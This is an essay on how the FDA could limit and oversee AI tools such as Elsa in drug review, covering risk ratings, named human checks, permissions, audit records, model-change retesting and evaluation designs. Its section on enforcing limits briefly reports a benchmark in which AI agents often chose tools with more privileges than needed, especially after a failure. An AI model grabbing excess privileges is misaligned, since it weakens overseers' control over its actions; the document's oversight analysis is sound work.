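"Elsa" and "safety review" are too broad to be entries on the list, because each covers many tasks. Drapeau describes the same problem in drug manufacturing. A company's inventory might use the same entry, "AI supporting deviation investigations", for an assistant that drafts a report from material a person supplies and for an agent that finds the material, selects related events, proposes a cause and passes the record on.

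Drapeau separates six things an agent might do: observe, interpret, recommend, decide, execute and approve. In a drug review, finding the patients with raised liver enzymes is observing, and calling them cases of drug-induced injury is interpreting. An entry should cover only one of the six and name the documents the tool may use and the output it returns. An entry such as "Copy the figures from the tables the reviewer names" is specific enough.

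Reviewers should write the list themselves, since a task that looks clerical can contain choices only they would notice, such as which denominator to use. The tool's usage logs are a good place to start, because some staff have probably found uses that no manager thought of.

### Rating influence and consequence

The two ratings come from *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), FDA's seven-step draft guidance for companies. A company first defines the question the model will help answer. It then defines the context of use, including what other evidence will bear on the question, and rates the risk. Next, it plans how to show that the model is credible for that use, carries out the plan, documents the results and any deviations, and decides whether the model is adequate.

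The risk rating has two parts, which the company rates independently. Model influence is how much the AI's output contributes compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome would be if the answer were wrong. The FDA gives two invented examples:

- Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which trial participants may go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. Influence and consequence are both high, so the risk is high.
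- An AI system checks the fill level of every vial of Drug B. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch, which makes the influence low and the risk medium.

The FDA tells companies to rate the consequence of a wrong decision without regard to how they use the model. A company therefore cannot call a question minor just because someone will look at the answer. It can lower only the model's influence on the decision, by bringing in other evidence.

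In the liver example, the question "Which patients had serious liver injury?" has a high consequence no matter how the reviewer answers it. If the AI search is the only search, as with Drug A, its influence is also high. If the reviewer goes through the full list of serious events and uses the AI to look for more cases, the influence is low. If the reviewer only checks the AI's summary, the influence stays high because that check adds no evidence.

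The FDA's "low" influence rating for the vials is a little generous, because a sample can miss individual vials that the system wrongly passed. An agency that copied this reasoning could rate a summary's influence as low after a random spot check, even though the check would leave most of the errors in place. A stricter rule would allow a "low" rating only if the other evidence could have revealed the error by itself.

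### Could the FDA apply this to itself?

The guidance was still a draft marked "Not for implementation" on the FDA's website in March 2026, and no final version appears to have come out since. In July PharmaVoice reported no change in the agency's policies on companies' use of AI. Even a final version would contain only recommendations.

Nothing prevents the FDA from using the same ratings for its own tools. The draft exempts "operational efficiencies", such as internal workflows, only when they do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results, so the exemption would not cover a search for liver injuries.

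Some parts of the draft fit badly. It is written for a model with a defined question, but reviewers ask Elsa about almost anything, so the agency would have to rate tasks instead of the tool. In the fourth step, the FDA may ask a company for details of the model's design and training data. An agency that uses a commercial model may be unable to get these details, but it can still test the output on cases the developers never saw. The FDA also asks companies to give confidence intervals, and to test the person and the AI together if a person is part of the process. An agency can do both without knowing how the developer trained the model.

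The harder problem is that a review division rating its own tools has an interest in finding them low-risk, whereas a company gets the FDA's view of its rating. Another office should therefore be able to raise the division's rating, much as the White House memorandum requires an independent reviewer for high-impact AI.

### From ratings to classes

A simple rule would allow a task if both ratings are low, require a named check if one is high and bar the task if both are. These ratings are illustrations:

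| Task | Influence | Consequence | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the grammar of a reviewer's email | Low | Low | Allowed |
| Draft the minutes of a routine meeting | High | Low | Named check: the chair reads them |
| Look for more liver cases after the reviewer's own search | Low | High | Named check: the reviewer opens each new case |
| List the serious side effects for a reviewer who has not looked for them | High | High | Barred |

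A barred task can come back in another form. If a company has not shown that its model is credible enough, the FDA lists five options: add other evidence to reduce the model's influence, test more rigorously or add development data, add controls, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the use. A division that wants help with serious side effects could take the first option and have a reviewer search the full event list as well, which would move the task from the last row of the table to the row above it.

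Two levels are coarse, and people will disagree about which one fits a task. The agency could have two reviewers rate each task separately and use the higher rating where they differ. It should also rate the specific question, not the whole application. Otherwise every task in a cancer drug review would be rated high-consequence, and the ratings would no longer distinguish a count of deaths from a count of trial sites.

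### Why "human in the loop" is too vague

Elsa's on-screen disclaimers in June 2025 described it as an assistive tool and not a "decision maker", according to RAPS (2025). They called for "appropriate human oversight" and asked users to verify the output. The FDA used similar words about its agents that December. Neither wording specifies who should provide the oversight or when that person should step in.

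Drapeau contrasts two workflows that both have a human in the loop. In one, AI gathers information, a person decides and AI carries out the decision. In the other, AI also interprets the information, decides and acts, and a person then approves the result. The second person may be just as diligent but has far less left to decide.

A usable rule states who has the authority to reject the output, what that person sees and when they can still change the outcome. "Human oversight of safety summaries" states none of this. A better version would be, "Before the safety section goes to the team leader, the clinical reviewer compares the AI's list of liver cases with the full list of serious events and adds or removes cases." The reviewer then sees events the AI did not select, while corrections are still easy to make.

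Drug factories already work under rules of this kind. The federal regulation 21 CFR 211.22 requires each manufacturer to have a quality control unit, often called the quality unit. Drapeau explains that this unit has both the authority and the responsibility to approve or reject ingredients, finished products, procedures and specifications. A machine operator may know why a batch is bad and still have no power to reject it.

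The FDA applied this rule to AI in April 2026 in *Purolea Cosmetics Lab MARCS-CMS 722591* (2026), a warning letter to a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs. The agency objected that the firm had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records without properly reviewing them. If the firm resumes production and uses AI for such work, any output must be "reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of its quality unit. The FDA had sent warning letters about AI before, but those concerned whether an AI system was itself a medical device, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026).

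The firm was an extreme case. Inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and the firm had released products without testing them for microbes. The letter does not bind the FDA's own reviewers. Still, the agency could replace "quality unit" with "primary reviewer" in the letter and have a clearer rule than any it has published for Elsa.

That rule would still need to state what the reviewer compares the output with. The firm had never done process validation, which is evidence that a manufacturing process reliably makes the intended product. The owner told inspectors she had not known the law required it, because the AI agent never told her. Someone who read the AI's documents for mistakes could easily have missed the same gap, because finding it would have meant starting from the regulations.

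### Enforcing and recording the limits

An agency can make some barred uses impossible. Drapeau separates what an agent can do from what an organisation permits, and recommends giving each agent its own minimal permissions instead of those of the person who starts it. In a drug review, an agent that searches for side effects needs to read one application but not to write in the review template. An agent that a division director starts should not be able to sign anything.

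Instructions alone are a weaker control than blocking an agent's access to the sign-off screen, because the agent may not follow them. Drapeau cites ToolPrivBench, a June 2026 test in which AI agents across several models often chose a tool with more privileges than the task needed. They did so more often after a tool had briefly failed, and general safety training did not reliably prevent it.

Locked prompts, which the European agencies have described, can restrict a tool further. But software cannot detect whether a reviewer treats a summary as a reading aid or as the answer, and anyone can retype a sentence from one window into another. For uses like these, the agency has to rely on the record.

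An ordinary audit trail might show that an agent changed a field at 2.32 pm. To find out why a case is missing, a colleague also needs the instruction, the model version, the documents searched, the passages returned and whatever the reviewer changed. The tool should save all of this automatically, because reviewers with deadlines won't do it themselves. They would add only their corrections and the reasons for them. If the permitted-use list specifies what to keep, nobody has to work out later whether a deleted summary was for the reviewer's own use or part of the record.

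Allowed tasks need much less record-keeping. An automatic log is enough for a grammar correction, and if staff had to fill in a form for every use, they would learn to do it without thinking.

### When a draft becomes the conclusion

A boundary can fail even when everyone follows it. Suppose the rule lets AI draft the safety section but requires the reviewer to decide its conclusions. The AI's draft includes the sentence "The liver findings do not raise a significant concern." The reviewer finds nothing clearly wrong with it, changes a few words and signs the section. The reviewer has formally reached a conclusion, but may never have formed their own view of the liver findings.

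An agency could have reviewers record their own view before they see an AI assessment. The tool could enforce this by hiding its text until the reviewer saves an entry. The entry has to be specific, because a reviewer could write "no major issues" without carefully assessing the evidence. For liver safety, it could list the cases the reviewer considers serious, the likely cause of each and what remains uncertain.

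Reviewers can miss fewer cases if they search before seeing the tool's list. Suppose a trial has 100 serious cases, and the tool and a reviewer searching alone would each miss 10. If the reviewer searches first and the two searches are independent, both miss about one case (0.1 × 0.1 × 100). If the reviewer only checks the cases on the tool's list, all 10 of the tool's misses remain. The real benefit would be smaller than nine cases, because vague patient narratives are hard for both, so they would miss some of the same cases.

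No published trial appears to have tested this remedy on drug reviewers. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, doctors answered before they saw the AI's answer, and some still gave up correct answers. No group saw the AI's answer first, so the experiment cannot show whether answering first helped. It did let the researchers count how often the AI changed a doctor's mind, and in which direction. An agency that saved reviewers' first views could do the same.

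Recording a view first uses up some of the time the tool saves. It makes sense for conclusions about safety, effectiveness and approval, but not for every paragraph. For the rest, the agency can restrict the drafting tool to findings the reviewer has already entered and have it leave the sentence that states the conclusion blank.

### When uses widen without a decision

The second kind of failure is gradual. Elsa went from summarising text to multi-step agents and agency-wide search in less than a year, and a rule written for the first version would have covered little of what the last one does. In Drapeau's manufacturing example, a quality reviewer shows that they can work well with an agent that retrieves records and drafts recommendations. Six months later, the company lets the same agent start workflows by itself. The reviewer, product and model are the same, but nobody has tested either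 the agent or the reviewer with the agent's new powers.

An agency can bar by default any use that is not on its list until a designated official adds it. New features stay off until someone has rated the tasks they make possible. Each entry also has an expiry date, so a use ends unless someone renews it. The agency should designate the official by post, such as director of the Office of New Drugs, rather than by name, so that the duty passes to the next person when staff change.

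Under a strict default, if approving a new use takes six months, reviewers will use the tool anyway and describe the use as something on the list. A short trial route would help by letting reviewers try a new use on an application the agency has already decided and report what went wrong.

Uses can also widen without any change to the software. At first, a reviewer searches the serious events, then uses the AI as a second check. After 30 applications in which the AI found everything, the reviewer starts with its list and skims the events. The entry still rates the AI's influence as low, but in practice it has become high. Requiring approval for new uses would not catch this, because nobody has requested one. The agency would have to look at how reviewers work.

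### Why a new model needs new tests

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, the Anthropic model that Elsa then ran on, after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Chew and Yang (2026) reported in *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini* that staff were to move to Google's Gemini or, for some purposes, OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to internal FDA messages, Gemini was already available within Elsa and was set to become its main model. The FDA does not appear to have said publicly when it completed the change or whether it retested Elsa on its review tasks.

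Chew and Yang, who advise companies, argue that replacing Claude in Elsa affects much more than one component. Elsa combines document stores, search software and stored instructions, which they describe as tuned to Claude's behaviour. They conclude that the FDA has to re-engineer and revalidate the whole system. That may be too strong if the search software stays the same, because the new model would receive the same passages. But the model could still produce different output from them, and only a test would show how it differs.

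When an agency replaces a model, it needs to compare which cases the old and new models miss, as well as their total scores. Suppose the agency has a test set of 200 serious cases, and each model finds 190. The old model missed 10 cases described only in narratives, so the agency told reviewers to read the narratives. The new model finds those but misses 10 cases in badly scanned tables. Both score 95%, but the reviewers are now checking the narratives when they should be checking the tables. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus showed this kind of difference in the *FDARxBench* test.

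The test set also has to be large enough. To rule out a miss rate above 5% with 95% confidence, the agency needs at least 59 independent cases, with none missed (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a rate above 1%, it needs at least 299, again with none missed. Few single trials have that many serious cases of one kind, so the agency would need to collect cases from past applications, with experts' answers, before any change of model.

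The FDA recommends that drug manufacturers plan in advance how often to monitor a model and what should prompt a retest. It also recommends repeating some or all of the assessment after a change, depending on how large the change is. For a review tool, the triggers for retesting should include a new model, a new stored instruction, a new search index, a new kind of document and wider permissions.

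Elsa's move also shows that an agency may get no notice of a model change. The boundary should therefore state what happens between the change and the new model's test. Allowed tasks could continue, while tasks under a named check could return to manual work until the new model passes. The file should show which model produced each output, because the review of one application may span both models. Chew and Yang warn that inconsistent AI analysis in the record could help someone challenge the decision in court.

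### Measuring compliance

An agency can monitor reviewers' checks by comparing the number of corrections they make with the number it should expect. This is a better measure than the number of completed checks, which shows only that reviewers marked the checks complete. Suppose tests show that a tool gets 2% of extracted figures wrong. If reviewers report checking 5,000 figures, they should have corrected about 100. If they corrected 10, either the tool is much more accurate on real applications than in tests or the reviewers are not really checking. An auditor can find out which by rechecking a few hundred of the figures.

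The same rule could set how much to check. As Drapeau notes, another manufacturing regulation, 21 CFR 211.68, ties the extent and frequency of checks on a computer system to its complexity and reliability. An agency could begin with frequent checks and reduce them for a task only after audits have shown that the error rate is low and that reviewers catch the errors that remain.

Auditors should also compare the tool's logs with the permitted-use list and interview reviewers about the order in which they work. During reviewer training, the agency can plant errors in AI output on old applications to see whether people catch rare mistakes. It should not do this in a live review, where a missed error could affect the decision. The office that promotes the tool should not run the audit.

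### Three sample entries

The following entries are illustrations and come from no agency's list. They use FDA job titles.

Extracting a side-effect table (allowed under a named check):

- Permitted use: The tool copies the number and percentage of patients with each side effect from tables the reviewer names, in one trial report. It may not group terms, leave out rows or apply a cutoff.
- Check: The reviewer compares the number of rows with the source. They then check every figure for a death, a serious event or an event the review discusses, and 20 of the others at random. If they find an error, they check the whole table.
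- Responsible person: The primary clinical reviewer, who can reject the table at any time before signing the review.
- Record: The table, the source pages, the model version and each correction.

The row count takes a minute and is the only part of this check that can reveal a missing side effect. It works because the reviewer has named the source tables. A request to find every side effect in the application would need its own entry and a stricter check, because a row count would not work there.

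Drafting a question to the company (allowed under a named check):

- Permitted use: The tool turns a reviewer's written note into a draft question. It may not decide what to ask.
- Check: The reviewer writes the note first, stating what is missing and why it matters. They then confirm that the draft asks for every case that meets a definition, and not only for more detail on the cases already found.
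- Responsible person: The primary reviewer approves the wording, and the project manager sends nothing without that approval.
- Record: The note, the AI draft and the question as sent.

A poor question does less lasting damage than a wrong conclusion because the reviewer can ask again, although a second round takes up review time. If the company finds the question confusing, the note also helps the agency explain what prompted it.

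Writing the benefit-risk conclusion (barred, with one exception):

- Permitted use: The tool may not propose, draft or reword the conclusion, or suggest how much weight each benefit and harm should have. After the reviewer has saved a complete conclusion, it may list figures that do not match the rest of the review and serious harms that the conclusion does not mention.
- Check: The template accepts no AI text in this field. The cross-discipline team leader reads the conclusion against the main trial results and the full list of serious harms, and can send it back before the signing official sees it.
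- Responsible person: The primary reviewer for the conclusion, and the official who signs the action letter for the decision.
- Record: The first saved version with its time, the tool's list, and any later change with the reviewer's reason.

The exception lets the tool point out an omission but not offer a view. The tool could still steer a reviewer by listing some harms and not others, so the team leader starts from the full list. The template cannot stop a reviewer from asking a chatbot for a conclusion and typing it in. If the team leader suspects this, they can ask the reviewer why the benefits outweigh the harms and which result would have changed their mind.

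## Should the boundary move as AI improves?

An agency that writes a permitted-use list has to decide whether the list can change as models improve. In June 2025, Makary and Prasad, then two of the FDA's leaders, proposed in the medical journal JAMA that generative AI take on a large role early by doing a "first pass" over the documents in an application. According to The Medicine Maker, the system in the FDA's pilot also generated standardised analytical tables. A first pass leaves the decision with officials, but it heavily influences that decision if reviewers start from those tables instead of the data.

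### The case for letting AI do more

Makary and Prasad argued mainly from the harm that delay causes. According to *Makary, Prasad lay out priorities for FDA* (Craven, 2025), they wanted pilot programmes that would give companies a decision in weeks instead of a year. They wrote that a shorter wait after the main trial results "has implications for public welfare".

Suppose a hypothetical drug would prevent 1,200 deaths a year, so finishing its review two months sooner would save 200 lives. Suppose the faster review also makes the agency more likely to miss a harm that would kill 2,000 people before the drug was withdrawn. The faster review would still save lives on balance if that probability rose by less than 10 percentage points (200 ÷ 2,000). For a drug that prevents 12 deaths a year, the limit would be 0.1 points. Avoiding delay is therefore a strong reason to speed up the review of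 a life-saving drug, but a weak reason to speed up the review of another hay fever tablet.

The FDA is also short of staff. It had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, according to Bilodeau (2026) in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*. The drug centre lost a net 1,093 employees in fiscal year 2025, after a net gain of 259 the year before (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA’s drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*). The agency is recruiting, but its 1,050 planned hires include inspectors and criminal investigators as well as reviewers (Fierce Biotech, *FDA says it's hiring more than 1,000 new staffers*).

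Staff shortages also predate the recent cuts. KFF Health News' *FDA's Drug Approval Team Copes With 700 Unfilled Jobs* described a similar problem in 2016. An agency that waits until it is fully staffed may wait a long time while applications keep arriving. Fierce Biotech reported that the FDA missed several review deadlines in the first half of 2025, including one for an ultra-rare disease treatment. Staffing may not explain all of the missed deadlines.

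Another argument is that human reviewers are inconsistent. Wagner, in *FDA's AI Tool Can Now Review Your Submission in Six Minutes*, suggests that AI could apply the same standards to thousands of submissions and so reduce differences between reviewers. He cites no study, and nobody appears to have published data on how often two drug reviewers reach different conclusions about the same application.

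Experts in other fields can disagree a great deal. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals. Before discussing them, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. Drug reviewers probably agree more often, because they share data, guidance and precedents.

AI can be inconsistent too. When Baig and colleagues showed models the same two proposals in the opposite order, the models' stated probabilities changed by up to 25 percentage points.

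Even so, a limit that never moves could eventually harm patients. Suppose a future tool misses 2 in 100 serious cases and a reviewer working alone misses 10. If the agency still barred the tool from searching, reviewers would miss 8 more of every 100 serious cases, and the tool's record in 2025 would not justify that.

### How much time would a first pass save?

According to Wagner, the FDA has said that tasks that took reviewers two to three days now take six minutes. Assuming eight-hour working days, the tool would be up to 240 times faster at those tasks, but the review as a whole would not speed up by that much.

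Suppose a review takes 1,000 hours of work, half of it spent gathering information, the share FDA officials have given. If AI cuts those 500 hours to 50 but reviewers need 150 to check its output, the review takes 700 hours, a worthwhile saving of 30%. Even if AI gathered the information instantly and perfectly, it could save no more than half the hours. Deadlines would probably shrink by less, since the team also has to wait for inspections and for the company's answers.

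Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, warns that finding and correcting AI errors could lengthen reviews. To determine whether Elsa shortens or lengthens them, an outsider would need a comparison of whole reviews done with and without it, which the FDA does not appear to have published.

Makary and Prasad's evidence that fast reviews are possible came from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the FDA finished in weeks what had taken a year. But Fierce Biotech pointed out that the pandemic programme included no mention of using AI for speed. Another part of their plan, having companies submit manufacturing plans, draft labels and packaging before the main trial ends, does not need AI either. The agency could therefore get some of the speed without moving the boundary. It is less clear whether the agency still wants faster reviews, because in November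 2026 it appeared to have shelved a fast-review voucher programme that Makary had launched (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

### The case for a limit that stays put

Some objections to a wider role for AI would remain no matter how accurate it became. One concerns accountability, since a reviewer answers for a conclusion and can lose their job over it, and US law leaves the approval decision to officials.

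Supporters of AI can reply that officials are already accountable for results from laboratory instruments they did not build. The comparison works for a narrow task, because officials can rely on tests of the instrument against known samples. It works badly for a conclusion drawn from 500,000 pages, because if no one at the agency can explain why the model gave one trial more weight than another, the official is accountable only in name. Accountability is therefore a good reason to let only people draw conclusions, but a much weaker reason to let only people run searches.

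Making AI more accurate also can't settle what level of risk is acceptable. Suppose a model perfectly predicts a migraine drug's effects. Out of every 100,000 patients, 20,000 get relief that no existing drug gives them, and one dies. Officials would still have to decide whether to allow the drug.

Someone could train a model on the FDA's past decisions and have it apply the same trade-offs to every new drug, perhaps more consistently than people do. This would be a useful check, since it might show, for instance, that the agency was about to refuse a drug with a better balance of benefits and harms than one it approved last year. If the model replaced officials, though, it would turn their predecessors' preferences into policy, including any the agency has come to regret, and deciding whether to keep those preferences is itself a regulatory judgement.

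Reviewers may also lose skill. Athni describes a risk of "regulatory deskilling", in which people who rely on AI for synthesis and analysis see less of the primary evidence and become worse at spotting errors themselves. Athni gives no measurements, and none seem to exist for drug reviewers, but the concern is plausible because medical officers learn to recognise an unusual liver case partly by reading many ordinary ones.

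The vacancies make this more pressing. If the FDA fills 1,000 jobs, the new reviewers will learn the work with Elsa at hand, and some will later become the team leaders who check everyone else. An audit in the first few years might find nothing wrong, because most of the people checking would have trained without AI. The agency could have each reviewer do one application in ten unaided. This would keep the skill in use and show how well staff perform without the tool, but it would give up some of the time saved.

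The last worry is that many reviews would depend on one model. Suppose five companies apply, over several years, to market drugs of the same class, and all five drugs cause the same rare harm. If each review has an independent 10% chance of missing the harm, all five reviews will miss it about once in 100,000 times (0.1⁵). If all five reviews use one model, with a 10% chance that it can't detect this harm, they will all miss it one time in ten. Human reviewers share training and guidance, so their errors also overlap, though surely less than this.

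A shared tool does have one advantage. Once someone finds the blind spot, the agency can correct the tool and rerun the search on every past application, which it cannot do with a reviewer's habits. But the agency needs some reviews that do not depend on the tool, or nobody may find the blind spot.

### Which tasks can a better model earn?

The two cases are mostly about different tasks. The argument from accuracy applies where something could show that an answer was wrong, and the argument from values applies where nothing could. These examples are illustrations:

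| Question in a review | What could show that an answer is wrong | Could a better model earn a wider role? |
|---|---|---|
| How many patients had liver enzymes above three times the upper limit? | The patient-level data | Yes, and soon |
| Has the search found every serious liver case? | A full search by several experts | Yes, after testing on many applications |
| Did the drug cause the injuries? | Later trials and years of use, though often not conclusively | Slowly, and alongside a reviewer's own assessment |
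| Is one case of liver failure in 10,000 patients acceptable for a hay fever drug? | Nothing in the data | No, but it can set out what each choice would lead to |

The question about cause has a correct answer, but the agency may not learn it for years, if ever. Until then, it can check the model's answers only against expert opinion. A model that agrees with the experts will share their mistakes, and when it disagrees, the model may be wrong or the experts may have overlooked something. The agency should therefore be slower to expand the tool's role in judging cause than in counting patients, even if the model seems equally good at both.

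A request such as "Summarise the liver risk" combines several of these questions, so an agency would have to split the request before a model could qualify to handle any part of it.

### Does judgement improve with other abilities?

Research on AI's scientific judgement suggests that an agency shouldn't assume a model that finds every liver case is also good at judging what the cases mean.

In *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm. A model wrote the proposals. Human researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers agreed with that researcher's choice an estimated 77% of the time. The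 best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

Almost every other model scored within the range that guessing could produce. They included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score was about 41%.

The test used only 92 pairs, so each model's score has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. That is too wide to rank the models, and a score slightly below 50% may be due to chance. Some of the gap may also come from how the test presents the proposals. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the scoring guide warned against this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. More reasoning also raised Fable 5's score, from 48% to 60%.

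Other tests give a mixed picture:

- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed studies better than a leading political scientist's published work but mostly failed to choose better questions. They also cite analyses in which AI's "experimental research taste" now exceeds that of human experts.
- *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI research proposals with papers that people went on to publish. In blinded reviews, experts put the AI proposals furthest behind on expected success and least behind on presentation.
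- Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group sets for its employees, including the two that lead its own index of AI capabilities.

The result on presentation is the most worrying for a drug agency, because a reviewer may take a well-written assessment for a well-judged one.

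All of this is only a rough guide to drug review. A research proposal describes work not yet done, while a drug application contains finished trials whose analyses a reviewer can rerun. Drug reviewers also have written standards and decades of precedent, which might make the task easier for a model. But *TASTE* gave the models two short texts to compare, whereas a drug application can run to hundreds of thousands of pages, and the important fact may be missing from them. Its correct answers were the preferences of a few researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. A model that scores 60% on *TASTE* could do well or badly on a question about liver injury, so the agency has to test models on the task it wants to delegate.

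### A test that could justify moving the line

One such test would have AI and human reviewers assess the same past applications without seeing each other's work. For each application, the agency would need:

1. Two human teams that had no part in the original review, working separately.
2. The AI tool alone.
3. A third human team using the tool under the check the agency proposes.
4. A panel of experts that grades all four reports in one template, without knowing who or what wrote each.

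Comparing the two unaided teams would provide the missing figure on how much drug reviewers differ. If they disagree on a fifth of the important findings, it makes little sense to require the tool to match either team on all of them. The results from the team with the tool matter most, because that is how the agency would use it.

The panel could build a master list of serious cases and major weaknesses from all four reports, the original review and anything learned after approval, then record what each report missed and how well it supported its conclusions. It should not score the reports only by how often they match the FDA's original decision, since that decision may have been wrong. The panel could judge whether the benefit-risk reasoning was complete, but it could not mark one weighting of benefits against risks as correct.

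The agency should also decide in advance how much worse than human reviewers the tool may be. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of serious cases, and the agency would accept a tool only if its miss rate is less than 5 percentage points higher. If the tool is as good as the reviewers, the agency would need to test each on about 445 serious cases to have an 80% chance of showing that the tool meets this limit, with the usual 5% risk of passing a tool that is 5 points worse. It would need more cases if those from the same trial tend to be missed together, and perhaps fewer because the tool and the reviewers assess the same cases.

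Judging whole applications is harder, because each gives only one overall conclusion. With 60 applications and 80% agreement, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, as wide as in *TASTE*. Halving it would take 240 applications, each with three human teams. An agency with 1,000 vacancies would be unlikely to have enough staff for this, so it makes sense to start with narrow tasks such as finding cases.

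The main weakness of using past applications is that the model's training text may include their outcomes. Vioxx, a painkiller, left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. A model asked to assess the original Vioxx application could report a heart risk based on the many articles about it in its training text rather than on the application itself. Removing the drug's name may not prevent this, since the disease, the dose and the number of patients can identify a famous trial. Human reviewers remember famous cases too, but far fewer of them.

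An agency can reduce the problem in several imperfect ways. It can turn off web search, ask the model to name the drug and what happened to it, and drop any application the model recognises. But a model may still use what it learned about a drug in training even if it fails to name the drug. The agency can also alter a copy of the data, such as by moving serious cases from the drug group to the placebo group, so that a remembered answer is wrong. This works for counts, but the altered application may no longer make medical sense as a whole.

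Refused applications that never became public are better test material. The FDA has these in its files, and Liu reports that the agency appears to have paused publishing complete response letters. Letters that stay private are less likely to enter a model's training text. But outside researchers could not repeat a test that used them, so the agency would in effect be checking its own work.

The cleanest design uses applications that the agency has not yet decided. The tool assesses each one while the reviewers do, and the agency seals the tool's output until they have finished. *IdeaTaste* similarly gave models only literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with papers from 2026. The drug reviewers' findings would be available within a year, but rare harms might take much longer to appear, and by then the agency would have replaced the model. The agency could keep the applications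 and run each new model on them, as long as that model's training text ended before the outcomes became public.

A good result should expand the tool's use only for the task that the agency tested. If the tool finds serious liver cases as reliably as two reviewers do, the agency could let it make the first search, while a reviewer independently searches a random sample of applications. Reviewers would still weigh benefits and harms. Before the test, while nobody yet depends on the wider use, the agency should also write down which result would reverse the change. A written rule matters even more at the FDA, where some analysts expect no permanent commissioner for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).
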